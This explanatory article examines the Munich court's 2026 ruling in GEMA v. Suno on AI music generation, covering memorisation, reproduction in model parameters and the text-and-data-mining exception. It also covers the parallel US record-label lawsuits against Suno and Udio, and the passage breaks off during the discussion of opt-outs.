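# GEMA v. Suno and the American record-label lawsuits against Suno and Udio

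## The parties, the rights and the rules at issue

*GEMA v. Suno* is a German copyright case against Suno, an American company whose AI program turns typed requests into songs. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I held that Suno had infringed the copyright in six well-known songs by training its models on them, storing them in those models and giving users new recordings that reproduced them. In June 2024 the three largest record companies had sued Suno and its rival Udio in the United States over the same kind of training. No court has yet decided in those cases whether the training was fair use, the defence both companies rely on. Several of the claims have ended in licensing deals.

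The contrast is partly due to differences between German and American law. But GEMA also enforces a different right from the American labels, and the Munich court had already heard its case in full while the American parties were still collecting evidence.

### The parties

Suno runs its generator from the United States, and users in Germany reach it through a website hosted there. The Munich regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) recorded in its judgment, LG München I (2026), that Suno released a test version in July 2023 and had more than 10 million users by May 2024. A free account allows ten songs a day for non-commercial use. Subscribers pay $10 a month for 500 songs or $30 for 2,000, and may use them commercially. Investors have since valued the company at $5.4 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. Udio is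 a competing generator from Uncharted Labs, so the New York case against it is titled *UMG Recordings v. Uncharted Labs*.

GEMA is a collecting society with around 103,000 members (King, 2026). Composers, lyricists and music publishers transfer rights in their songs to it, and it licenses those rights in bulk, collects the money and goes to court when somebody uses the songs without a licence. GEMA sued Suno over the music, but not the lyrics, of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The trade news service Complete Music Update called the small number of songs a deliberate tactic to keep the burden of evidence manageable.

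The American claimants are Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group, usually called the majors. All three also have music publishing businesses, but they are suing as record labels, and the works they list are recordings. Warner has settled with both Suno and Udio, and Universal has settled with Udio. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno in a federal court in Massachusetts, and Sony alone is still suing Udio in New York.

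### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song has two copyrights, one in the musical composition and one in the sound recording. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* defines a musical composition as music, including any accompanying words. The composition's author is generally the composer, along with any lyricist. A sound recording results from fixing a particular series of sounds, and its author is the performer or the producer. Recording contracts nearly always transfer the copyright in the sound recording to the label.

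*Sound Recordings*, a law textbook chapter from the University of Oregon, uses "I Shot the Sheriff" as an example. Bob Marley wrote the song and owned the composition. Island Records owned the Wailers' 1973 recording, and RSO Records owned the version Eric Clapton released a year later. Marley owned the composition in both recordings.

The two rights also differ in scope. The owner of a composition has a claim wherever the song appears in recognisable form, whoever sings it and on whatever instruments. American law allows musicians to re-record a song after its first release, but they must pay the composition's owner under a compulsory licence, as the Copyright Office explains in *Circular 50*. The American right in sound recordings, which Congress created in 1971 mainly to stop the sale of pirated copies, is much narrower. It does not extend to an "independent fixation of other sounds",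 even if those sounds imitate the original. A band could use the same musicians, studio and microphones to produce a perfect imitation without infringing the copyright in the first recording. Taylor Swift used this rule when she re-recorded her early albums, whose original recordings she did not own.

The rule is now in section 114(b) of the US copyright statute, Title 17 of the United States Code. The current wording requires the new recording to consist "entirely" of independently fixed sounds, so a track that samples the original audio cannot rely on the rule.

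A user might paste the lyrics of "Forever Young" into a music generator, ask for 1980s synth-pop with male voices, and get back a track in which an unfamiliar voice sings the melody that the German band Alphaville made famous. GEMA's staff and lawyers did more or less this, using a prompt that contained the lyrics, title and style but no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The songwriters, Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd and Frank Mertens, can object to the track itself, because the melody is theirs no matter who or what sings it. Under American law, the label that owns Alphaville's recording cannot object to the track if every sound on it is new, however closely it resembles the recording.

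Training the generator required copying Alphaville's recording, and the label can object to that earlier act because it falls squarely within the label's right. It also falls within the songwriters' right, since a copy of the recording is also a copy of the song in it. Songwriters can therefore attack both the training and the output, whereas a label is largely confined to the training unless it can find its own audio in the output. This makes a lawsuit by record labels much more exposed to a fair use defence of training than a lawsuit by songwriters.

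### How a music generator is made and used

The Munich judgment describes in unusual detail how Suno built versions 3.5 and 4 of its generator, the two versions at issue in that case. The court presented the steps below as undisputed between the parties.

Suno first assembled millions of complete tracks in the United States. It needed complete tracks because excerpts don't show how a song develops over several minutes. The six GEMA songs came from YouTube by stream-ripping, which means saving a streamed track as a file, typically with a tool such as the free program yt-dlp.

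YouTube tries to prevent stream-ripping with what is known as the rolling cipher. Every video has two web addresses, a visible one for the page where it plays and a hidden one for the media file. YouTube generates the hidden address with a complex algorithm that changes frequently. Anyone can play the song for free, but keeping a permanent copy is hard. Suno got round the cipher. Copies first arise at this stage, when the developer stores an audio file that contains both a recording and a composition.

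Suno then converted and reformatted the files, computed spectrograms (charts of how a sound's energy spreads across frequencies over time), divided the material into training, validation and test sets, and stored backups. Several of these operations may produce further copies. Suno also gathered titles, genres, lyrics and other metadata from freely accessible websites and linked them to the audio files in "bundles".

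The next step turned the bundles into tokens, small units made up only of numbers. An audio token describes a slice of sound about 10 to 50 milliseconds long, so a four-minute song yields roughly 5,000 to 24,000 slices. The token encodes properties such as loudness, timbre and whether a voice is present, and omits some detail by design.

Training itself starts with parameters, which are numbers with random initial values. Suno adjusted these over many cycles and billions of arithmetic steps, using data from the recordings. Its system combines two neural networks, a transformer and a diffusion model. The transformer, the design behind most chatbots, calculates the probability of each possible next token in a sequence. Suno trained the diffusion model on audio with artificial noise added, so that it could estimate the noise in a signal, subtract part of it, and repeat until little noise remained.

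The finished model contains no audio files, but the parties dispute whether it contains songs. GEMA argued that the model had memorised the six songs, meaning that its parameters fixed them so firmly that it could produce them again. Suno replied that the parameters hold only general patterns. If GEMA is right, as the Munich court found, every stored copy of the model may also be a copy of the songs. An outside hosting provider keeps Suno's model on servers in Germany to shorten waiting times for users there, so this possible copy is in Germany even though the training took place in America.

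The last participant is the user, who enters a prompt that may contain lyrics or a description, a style and a title. Within seconds the generator returns two recordings, which the user can play, share or download. The networks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same probabilities. The system then picks a token at random from among the probable ones, so a user who enters the same prompt twice can receive quite different songs. Suno stores the recordings on servers it provides, and playing one creates a temporary copy in the memory of the user's device. If a recording reproduces a protected song, both the stored copy and the temporary copy are also copies of that song.

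GEMA challenged the copies made in the United States for training, the model on German servers, and the model's output. The labels' American cases mainly concern the training copies and how Suno and Udio obtained the audio.

### The two legal defences

Suno invoked American law for the training and German law for the rest, and each has its own rule on unlicensed copying.

The American rule is fair use. Under section 107 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, *Limitations on exclusive rights*, fair use of a copyrighted work is not infringement, and a court must consider at least four factors in deciding whether a use is fair. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education. Judges also ask under this factor whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. The second is the nature of the copyrighted work.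 The third is how much of the work the defendant took and how substantial that part was in relation to the whole. The fourth is the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value. Congress did not assign weights to the factors. The House committee that reported on the provision in 1976 thought a general definition impossible and left each case to "be decided on its own facts".

The European rule is narrower and more mechanical. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which Germany enacted as section 44b of its Copyright Act, permits copying for text and data mining, meaning the automated analysis of digital works for information about patterns, trends and correlations. Both businesses and researchers may use the exception. Whoever makes the copies must have lawful access to the work and delete the copies once they are no longer needed for the analysis. The exception does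 not apply if the rights holder has opted out, and for works available online the opt-out must be machine-readable.

### What each kind of ruling decides

The Munich ruling is a first-instance judgment, which is a trial court's full decision of a dispute. The court establishes the facts, applies the law and orders remedies, and the losing side can then ask a higher court to overturn the result. Suno said it would consider an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). Under the judgment's terms, GEMA may enforce it before it becomes final by providing security of €150,000 for each of the four prohibitions against Suno, so King's description of the judgment as not yet enforceable needs qualification.

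In an American civil case, a judge may rule on narrower questions before deciding the whole case. A defendant can begin with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. If the judge denies the motion, the plaintiff still has to prove those facts.

In November 2026 sixteen more musicians and estates joined a class action in Boston that accuses Suno of exploiting artists' names and voices, a claim outside copyright. The next day the judge denied Suno's earlier motion to dismiss in light of the new complaint. The denial looks procedural, since the motion attacked a complaint that the plaintiffs had just replaced, but Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, took it as the judge keeping the case alive.

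The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence to the other. A motion for summary judgment usually follows. A judge can then decide a claim or defence without a trial if the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. Both sides in the Massachusetts case are expected to seek summary judgment on fair use. Under the schedule in force in July 2026, they had until 9 April 2027 to file, so a ruling before the spring of 2027 is unlikely.

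### Timeline

- 24 June 2024: Universal, Sony and Warner sue Udio in New York. In the same month they sue Suno in Massachusetts, at first over 560 recordings.
- 21 January 2025: GEMA sues Suno in Munich, four days after sending it a formal warning.
- November 2025: Warner settles with Suno and grants it a licence. Universal and Warner also reach deals with Udio in late 2025. In Munich, GEMA wins a separate case against OpenAI over song lyrics; OpenAI has appealed, as GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* notes.
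- 9 March 2026: The Munich court hears the Suno case, a date that the law firm tracker CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) gives.
- 21 May 2026: Universal and Sony ask to add 61,026 recordings to their case against Suno.
- 29 June 2026: The New York court refuses to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to the case against Udio, which stays at 333.
- July 2026: Sony files a second lawsuit against Udio, reported by Moon (2026), in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*.
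- 31 July 2026: The Munich court rules for GEMA.
- 18 September 2026: Universal and Sony file a second lawsuit against Suno, over 60,202 recordings. The Massachusetts judge had told them to bring a parallel case instead of enlarging the first, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Suno maintains that its newest model, v6, uses only licensed music. The labels dispute this, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*.
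- November 2026: Owners of rights in the music of Elvis Presley and Eminem sue Suno, as Chen (2026) reported in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*.
- 1 December 2026: The New York court orders Udio to give Sony a sample of its logs of prompts and outputs by 18 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026).

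## GEMA v. Suno: songs stored in the model and reproduced in its output

GEMA gave the Munich court one AI-generated recording for each of the six songs at issue. The judges concluded from those recordings that, under German law, Suno's outputs copied the songs and its model contained them. They could reach the first conclusion by listening. The second is more contentious, because nobody showed the court a song inside the model. It also matters more to other developers, since it makes the model itself an infringing copy.

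### Six recordings from 338 prompts

GEMA's prompts to versions 3.5 and 4 contained only the original lyrics, the title and a style. LG München I listed the styles and the number of identical prompts for each song. Suno returns two recordings per prompt, so each number in the last column is double the one before it.

| Song | Style entered | Identical prompts | Recordings returned |
|---|---|---|---|
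| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus only) | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 |

GEMA limited its claim on "Mambo No. 5" to the chorus because the song builds on an older piece by Pérez Prado, whose heir did not sign GEMA's agreement. David Lubega (Lou Bega) and Christian Pletschacher looped a riff from Prado's piece and wrote a new vocal part over it. The court considered the riff generic and the chorus a work in its own right, so GEMA could sue on the chorus without the heir.

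GEMA entered the same prompt a total of 176 times for "Atemlos". PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* describes the disputed version as having taken 176 prompts to produce, but it could have come from any of them. GEMA told the court that other attempts had also produced infringing tracks, and that it had picked the most striking one for each song. It did not file the rest, so there could have been one match among the 352 recordings or dozens, and nobody can calculate a success rate from these figures.

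Repetition makes a rare result more likely to appear. Suppose each recording had a 1 per cent chance of reproducing the song recognisably, independently of the others. The chance of at least one match in 352 recordings would be 1 − 0.99^352, or about 97 per cent. In the eight recordings for "Mambo No. 5" it would be only about 8 per cent. Repeated attempts can therefore explain how GEMA obtained matches that the model produces only occasionally, but not why the model produces them at all, since the chance of arriving at the melody of a whole song by accident is negligible even over thousands of attempts.

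Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results with thousands of elaborate prompts over several months. The judges called this simply wrong. GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts in all, but only 338 concerned the six songs. Repeating a prompt also doesn't push the model towards a particular result, because the same input and parameters produce the same probabilities each time. The judges contrasted repetition with using a prompt whose suggestive instructions change the context.

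The 3,441 other prompts still matter because GEMA tried other songs too and chose which ones to sue over. The six songs are therefore not a random sample of the music in Suno's training data, and they don't show how many songs the model could reproduce.

### How closely the recordings match

Suno denied that any of the six songs was original enough for copyright. To be original under EU law, a piece of music must be its author's own intellectual creation, the result of free creative choices. Suno's expert had conceded some originality in at least parts of five of the songs. "Rasputin" was a harder case, because the second part of its verse closely resembles the Turkish folk song "Kâtibim". The court found the song original because of the way its writers joined that material to a new chorus.

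The court then compared the songs with Suno's recordings. None of the recordings was an exact copy, so GEMA relied on section 23 of the German Copyright Act, which extends the author's rights to adaptations and other reworkings. A new piece falls outside those rights only if it keeps a sufficient distance from the original. The court asked whether at least one of the creative elements that make the original eligible for protection was still recognisable in the output. Even a short passage can be enough, and a different overall impression is no defence. The court saw no need to distinguish adaptation from reproduction under section 16, because an adaptation saved in a file is also a reproduction.

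At the hearing on 9 March 2026, the court played all six originals and all six outputs. Suno wanted a court-appointed expert to assess the resemblance. The judges refused because the legal test is what an average listener recognises, and they counted themselves as average listeners. They had also refused an expert on originality because the test there is the view of people reasonably familiar with music, and they counted themselves among those people too.

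Both sides had filed reports by their own musicologists, and the judges went through the notation bar by bar. Suno's transcription differed from GEMA's only in isolated places.

The judges analysed "Atemlos" more closely than any other example. The output has the same tempo and key as the original and the same four sections, including the unusual extra passage after the chorus. The rhythm of the verse is identical. The chorus melody is nearly identical and ends on the same G-sharp minor chord, where a listener to this kind of pop would expect a major one. However, the output leaves out the intro and the short outro, omits a leap to the upper octave before the chorus, and begins the rising figure in the bridge a bar and a half early. The judges thought a listener would still recognise the song despite these differences.

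The match for "Daddy Cool" seems to be the weakest. The judges had "no doubts" about the other five songs, but for this one they relied more on structure. In the original, a low male voice sings a phrase that starts just after the beat, a choir answers, and the chorus then lands on the beat. The output keeps that question-and-answer pattern and most of the vocal line, but it thins out the bass riff, changes one of the four chords and has string parts that only correspond to the original ones. If a higher court applied a stricter test of recognisability, this is probably the song GEMA would lose on.

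### From the output back to the model

Suno's lawyers defined memorisation as a state of the model, regurgitation as the output of an exact copy, and "memorisation effects" as outputs that merely resemble training material. They argued that GEMA had shown only memorisation effects, and that these prove nothing about the state of the model. GEMA replied that researchers do not use the term "memorisation effects".

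LG München I defined a model as having memorised a work if its parameters contain at least part of the work's content, beyond patterns and correlations, even if that content is incomplete or inexact. The court accepted that a model may learn from a song without memorising it, so GEMA had to show that Suno's model had memorised the six songs at issue.

The judges inferred from the outputs that the six songs were stored in the model. Suno admitted that the songs were in its training data. The outputs were long, complex and very close to the songs, which ruled out coincidence, and Suno had not suggested coincidence. The judges reasoned that if the prompts did not contain the music, it must have come from the model.

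Much therefore depends on how far lyrics determine a tune. Suno argued that the number of syllables, the stresses and the punctuation dictate the rhythm and the outline of the melody, so anyone who pastes in the complete lyrics has already supplied much of the song. The judges conceded only that a stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat. The words do not fix the pitches, intervals, chords, key or tempo, and the same text works as a slow ballad or a fast dance track. The "Atemlos" output supports the judges, because its key and tempo matched the original even though the prompt specified neither.

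Suno also came close to conceding the point in one of its arguments. Its lawyers said that a training set may contain several versions of the same work, which strengthens the statistical links between the work's title, genre or lyrics and its musical properties. They said a user who enters those details, especially rare ones, will then get music with mostly similar properties. Suno used this to explain how patterns produce resemblance, but the judges cited it when discussing what causes memorisation, alongside research suggesting that repeated training examples may be a cause.

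Identical prompts produce different tracks, which Suno presented as evidence of a system built for creative variety. The court replied that both networks calculate the same result from the same input, and that chance enters only when the system selects among the probable tokens. A song can therefore be present in the model even if the selection step often leads to a different track, so one output per song was enough to show that the model contained it.

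That argument rebuts an objection but adds little proof of memorisation, because a generator that had learned only general patterns would be just as deterministic. The evidence for memorisation is the length and closeness of the match.

Suno also argued that its model's parameters did not have enough storage space for even 1 per cent of the training data, and that GEMA could not explain why the model should have kept these six songs in particular. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored everything. Suno trained on millions of recordings, so a model with room for only 0.01 per cent of them could still hold hundreds. Famous songs that exist online in many versions would be the most likely to be stored.

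Suno also asked for a court-appointed expert on whether the model had stored the songs, and the judges again refused. They wrote that whether parameters can amount to a reproduction is a legal question, and that they were not assuming that the model worked like a database or that the outputs were exact copies. They added that Suno had not sufficiently addressed the studies GEMA had filed and had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs.

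This refusal is easier to criticise than the ones about music. Suno attributed the matches to the influence of the lyrics, and an expert could have tested that explanation by entering the lyrics of songs that Suno had never trained on and checking how often the generator produced their real melodies. If it almost never did, Suno's explanation would fail. The court instead rejected the explanation on the basis of general musical knowledge. It was probably right, given how specific the matches are, but an experiment would have been harder to attack on appeal.

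### Why numbers can count as a copy

Suno argued that the model contains no copy of the songs in the legal sense, even if it can produce them. German law defines reproduction broadly. The Federal Court of Justice interprets section 16 to mean that a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The EU directive behind the provision covers reproduction "by any means and in any form".

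Suno discards information at every stage, which makes it harder to argue that the model stores songs. Turning the audio into tokens deliberately drops detail, a loss known as quantisation, and nobody can reconstruct the original sound exactly from the tokens. Suno then uses the tokens only to adjust the model's parameters.

The judges compared the loss of detail to MP3 compression, which keeps only the parts of a signal that people can hear. Courts still treat an MP3 file as a copy of the song. The judges thought quantisation similarly removes detail that people hardly perceive. They also cited a paper by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, which Suno had filed, for the point that researchers don't require identical pixels to call an image memorised.

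The judges' second comparison addressed the fact that a song has no identifiable location in the model. A progressively stored JPEG scatters the information about a picture through the file, so no single fragment is a recognisable piece of the picture, but the whole file is a copy of it. The judges thought a model's parameters could likewise contain a copy of a song when taken together, without each parameter having to be protected individually.

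Both analogies answer the objections they address well, but Suno's model still differs from an MP3 player. An MP3 player needs only the file and plays the same recording every time, while Suno's model also needed the lyrics and produced varying results. Suno's lawyers made this point by saying that no "parameter player" exists. The court replied that the generator serves as one, since an ordinary user with a screen and a simple prompt can make the songs audible. It added that a copy is still a copy even if only someone with special knowledge can make the work perceptible, though it acknowledged that legal commentators disagree on this point.

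The court also asserted that a person with full access to the parameters could retrieve the songs repeatably and independently of context. Repeatable retrieval is plausible, because the same prompt should give the same track once someone fixes the random choices. It is more doubtful that retrieval would be independent of context, since it would presumably still need a prompt, and the court cited no test on Suno's model. The court did not consider the point essential, because in its view the law does not require a copy to be repeatable.

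Suno's other main authority was *Levola Hengelo*, a 2018 decision in which the EU's Court of Justice refused copyright protection for the taste of a cheese because nobody can identify a taste precisely and objectively. Suno argued that a copy must meet the same requirement. The Munich judges answered that the requirement concerns what qualifies as a work and does not apply to copies.

German law applies to all of this only because the court treated the copies of the model on servers in Germany as reproductions on German territory. The text-and-data-mining exception did not excuse those copies.

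In April 2026, after the hearing, Suno told the court that it no longer kept any model weights (the trained parameters) in Germany. The judges disregarded this statement because it came too late. They added that the change would not have removed the risk of repetition, since Suno had not given a binding undertaking backed by a penalty. Another developer might still choose to serve German users from abroad, accepting slower responses. That would remove the basis for a finding of storage in Germany, but probably not for findings about what German users receive.

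### Why Suno is responsible for the outputs

Suno argued that the person who typed the prompt made the recording. It said that GEMA's people had entered complete lyrics, against its terms of use, to obtain infringing tracks, and that a company that merely supplies software does not commit its users' infringements. The court held Suno responsible. The judges reasoned that simple, open-ended prompts did not control the specific content of the outputs, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), a law firm's summary of the full judgment.

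The court had used the same premise, that lyrics and a style leave the music open, to find memorisation. If that is right, the music came from the model and Suno is responsible for it. An appeal court that gave more weight to the lyrics would therefore weaken both findings. Suno also allows users to upload sample recordings, and the court's reasoning would not easily apply to somebody who uploads "Forever Young" and asks for a close imitation, because that user has supplied the melody as well.

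Suno also pointed to its safeguards, including a filter that it said reliably blocks copyrighted lyrics. GEMA replied that Suno had not introduced any such measures when GEMA sued, and that they would in any case prevent only the output and not remove the songs stored in the model.

GEMA lost one argument, its main one, which relied on the right of making available (section 19a). That right covers on-demand services such as streaming, where members of the public can reach a work from a place and at a time of their choosing. The court held that a user who may need up to 176 identical prompts to get the song is not choosing the time.

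Here the judges themselves read 176 as the number of prompts required, which the evidence does not establish. Their sounder reason was that GEMA had the burden of proving that users could reach the songs with each prompt, and had not done so. GEMA claimed to have further infringing recordings of the six songs, but even after Suno had disputed the claim in detail, it filed only alleged infringements of other songs. A single striking example per song was enough to prove memorisation, but not that users could reliably reach the song. The claim failed for all six songs, including "Mambo No. 5", which had four prompts.

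The failure made little difference to GEMA because it had pleaded section 15(2) as a fallback. That section gives authors a general right to communicate their works to the public, and the specific rights in the statute, such as making available, are examples of it. German courts also recognise forms of communication that the statute does not name where EU law requires this. The court applied the general right to both the offer of the model and the outputs.

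According to PPC Land, the judges held that Suno communicates the works to the public directly by providing the model. They found that public large enough because anyone with an internet connection can use the service, which had more than a million paying subscribers. They also found that the songs reached a new audience through a different technical process, because training had turned them into memorised works for users of a music generator.

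Suno had objected that each output goes to one user, who may never publish it, and that nobody else can reliably obtain the same output. The court counted the audience of the whole service rather than that of each recording. This reasoning fits the offer of the model, which is the same for everyone, better than it fits a private track that only one person hears. Its extension to private tracks looks like a promising target for an appeal.

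Suno's last defence was the hosting safe harbour in Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects companies that store information supplied by their users, provided they don't know that the material is illegal. The court rejected this defence because the outputs are Suno's own content. The users had supplied words and a genre, but GEMA was suing over the music. The same court had ruled similarly in May 2026, PPC Land reports, when it held Google liable for defamatory statements in its AI-written search summaries.

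### Challenges to the storage finding

The theory that a model can contain a copyrighted work predates the Suno case. On 11 November 2025, the same chamber of the Munich court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, as Thyagarajan reported in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. Very simple prompts had been enough to make ChatGPT output complete lyrics, including those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) from the Swiss collecting society SUISA.

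The Suno judgment applied to music nearly the same legal reasoning that LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) had applied to words. The headnotes to the earlier judgment state that a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt, and that a memorised text is a reproduction because it is physically fixed in the model and can be made perceptible. Lyrics can be compared word for word, but the Suno judges had to decide how much musical resemblance was enough.

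The two rulings come from the same chamber, so they should not count as independent support for each other. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). If the higher court decides that parameters cannot hold a copy of a text, the finding about music will be hard to defend. German legal scholars disagree on the question, as the Suno judges acknowledged. Some scholars had endorsed the court's view of reproduction in the OpenAI case, according to a slide presentation by the law professor Achim Förster (2026).

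A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. It ruled on 4 November 2025 that the model's weights contain no copies of the pictures used to train it. PPC Land says the two courts answered the same technical question differently, and as of August 2026 it knew of no appeal ruling in either country.

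The two courts' questions overlap less than that suggests. The English court made a finding of fact about one image model, while the Munich finding concerns six songs that two versions of a music model had demonstrably reproduced. It is quite possible that most training works leave only general traces in a model while a few famous ones remain recoverable. The Munich judges wrote that "not all models memorize their training data".

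However, there is probably still a real legal disagreement. The Munich court treats a song as stored in the model if users can generate a recognisable version of it. A court that looks for stored copies in the ordinary sense could accept the same technical evidence and find no copy.

Within the EU, the Court of Justice could settle what reproduction means, because the term comes from a directive. Suno asked the Munich judges to refer the case there, but SKW Schwarz notes that they declined, saying existing decisions had already clarified the concept sufficiently. The decisions they relied on for the meaning of reproduction dealt with such things as digitised books, MP3 players and satellite decoders, and none concerned a trained model. A higher German court may well find the concept less clear.

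There is little direct research on memorisation in music models. The Munich judges relied on a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues, *Bob's Confetti*, which tested Suno among other systems. Roh's team wrote nonsense texts that imitated the sound, rhymes and cadence of well-known songs, entered these instead of the original lyrics, and compared the resulting music with the originals. They used automatic scores for features such as melody, rhythm and harmony, together with human judgements. According to LG München I's summary of the results, Suno's model was particularly prone to produce music very close to the copyrighted song when given such a text.

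The study supports GEMA's case, because the model reproduced the music even without the real words. It also gives Suno an argument, since it confirms that the sound of a text strongly influences what the model produces. But sound alone could hardly lead to one specific existing melody unless the model had learned to connect the two. The experiment also casts doubt on lyric filters as a remedy, because a filter that looks for the exact words would miss nonsense text that sounds like them.

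Researchers can also test language models for memorisation by measuring how confidently a model predicts each part of a text. Unusually high confidence points to memorisation. The Munich judges mentioned this method but did not need it, because they could compare the training data with the outputs. Using it on Suno would require the model's internal probabilities, which Suno does not give its users. Outsiders can show that Suno reproduces particular songs, but they can't work out what share of its millions of training recordings it could reproduce.

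## GEMA v. Suno: why the text-and-data-mining exception did not apply

After the Munich judges found the six songs in Suno's model, Suno argued that section 44b of the German Copyright Act, the exception for text and data mining, permitted those copies. The judges rejected this defence because storing a song in a finished model does not serve any analysis, and because Suno had no lawful access to the recordings, having bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. They agreed with Suno that the exception applies to AI training in principle, so the ruling does not mean that every developer needs a licence to train on copyrighted works in Germany.

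### How the exception works

Analysing a song does not infringe copyright, because copyright does not protect information such as how often pop choruses end on a minor chord. But a computer usually has to copy the song before analysing it, and that copy would infringe without an exception. Section 44b permits the copy on four conditions.

| Condition | Suno's conduct | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|
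| The copy serves an automated analysis | Trained on the recordings, which left the six songs in the model | Not met for the songs in the model |
| The copier has lawful access to the work | Ripped the songs from YouTube by getting round the rolling cipher | Not met |
| The owner has not opted out | Copied the songs despite opt-outs that GEMA considers valid and Suno does not | Not decided |
| The copier deletes the copy once the analysis no longer needs it | Stored backups of the training data; the songs remained in the model | Not decided |

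A copier who fails one condition loses the exception, so the court had no need to examine all four.

LG München I divided the development of a model into phases. The developer first collects and converts the training data, then trains the model. The exception in section 44b mainly concerns the first phase, but Suno did that work in the United States, where American law governs it. The judges therefore considered the exception only for the songs contained in the copies of the model on German servers. They did not have to decide whether it would have permitted Suno's training files.

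### Why songs in the model fall outside the exception

Suno first argued that the parameters need no exception because they are merely the results of an automated analysis and contain no copies. This argument failed because the court had already found memorisation. Suno argued in the alternative that section 44b covers every copy connected with data mining, whether it arises during training or later.

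The judges replied that Article 4 of the EU directive permits only copies made for text and data mining. A developer who converts a recording into another format so that software can analyse it makes such a copy. The song that remains in the model's parameters after training is not kept for analysis, so the exception does not cover it.

They also considered why the exception gives authors no payment. Lawmakers assumed that copies used only for analysis would not affect an author's income, since nobody listens to them, and the directive's recitals describe the likely harm to rights holders as minimal. That assumption fails if the model can play the song to its users.

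The legislative history supported Suno's argument that the exception was meant for machine learning. The German government's explanation of section 44b mentions machine learning as a basic technology for AI, and the European Commission had published a strategy on AI in April 2018, a year before the directive. The judges accepted all of this and added that the exception would extend to new technology even if lawmakers had not thought of it. But they concluded that an exception for the copying required for training does not permit every copy that remains afterward.

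Suno also cited a parliamentary document as evidence of an intention to allow all copies that accompany data mining. The judges pointed out that the document concerned an earlier German exception for scientific research. They also doubted that the explanation of a national statute could determine the meaning of an EU directive.

The judges refused to apply the exception to memorisation by analogy, which a court might do to fill a gap that lawmakers had failed to foresee. They refused because the interests at stake are different. An analogy would leave songwriters unpaid for a use that affects their income, and would make them bear a risk that only the developer creates.

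Suno's last argument on this point relied on the EU's AI Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Suno argued that these duties make sense only if a company may sell a model without licences for everything in it, and that a company that fulfils them has done all that copyright law requires. The judges disagreed. According to its recitals, the Act leaves copyright law unaffected, and the summary is meant to help owners enforce their rights. The duties also took effect on 2 August 2025, after the infringements. Even the code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act states that following the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

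The court's reading of the exception seems convincing if the model really contains the songs, because it is hard to explain what analysis a playable copy of "Forever Young" serves once training is over. The finding that the model contains them is the weaker part of the argument. *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026), a critique of the judgment by the law firm Freshfields, focuses on that finding and on the lack of an independent technical expert.

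### Free to listen to, but not to download

The second ground concerns how Suno obtained the songs. A developer has lawful access to a work if the work is freely available online or the developer has a licence to use it. The judges held that access is not lawful if the developer unlawfully overcomes a barrier to get the work.

Anyone can play the six songs on YouTube, but the rolling cipher is meant to prevent downloads. The judges cited a 2024 decision of the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg and classified the cipher as an effective technical measure under section 95a of the Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing such measures. Suno objected that a measure it had bypassed could not be effective. The judges answered that the prohibition would be unnecessary if it covered only measures that were impossible to bypass.

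An appeal court might be harder to persuade that Suno's access to the songs was unlawful. The songs were free to hear, and the directive treats freely available online content as lawfully accessible. Suno could argue that it had lawful access and at most broke a separate rule about copying. It makes a similar distinction in its defence under American law, which bans the act of bypassing access controls but not the act of bypassing copy controls.

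The Munich judges distinguished access for listening from access for downloading. This makes practical sense, because data mining requires a file and a right to listen does not include a right to the file. But the statute refers to lawful access to the *work*, and a higher court could read those words more literally.

The lawful-access ground would probably not change the outcome of GEMA's own case. If a higher court finds no songs in the model, GEMA's claim about storage fails and Suno does not need the exception. If the court finds the songs there and agrees that storing them serves no analytical purpose, the exception fails whether or not access was lawful. Lawful access would be decisive only if the court thought that section 44b could cover stored songs. The ground matters much more for a company that assembles its training data in Germany, because ripping audio from YouTube would make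 the training files themselves unlawful.

### The disputed opt-outs

GEMA also argued that rights holders had opted out. It had published a reservation of rights for its whole repertoire in the legal notice on its own website, and said that its licensing terms required licensees to declare one too. It also claimed that YouTube had opted out in three ways:

- YouTube's robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to avoid, excluded crawlers.
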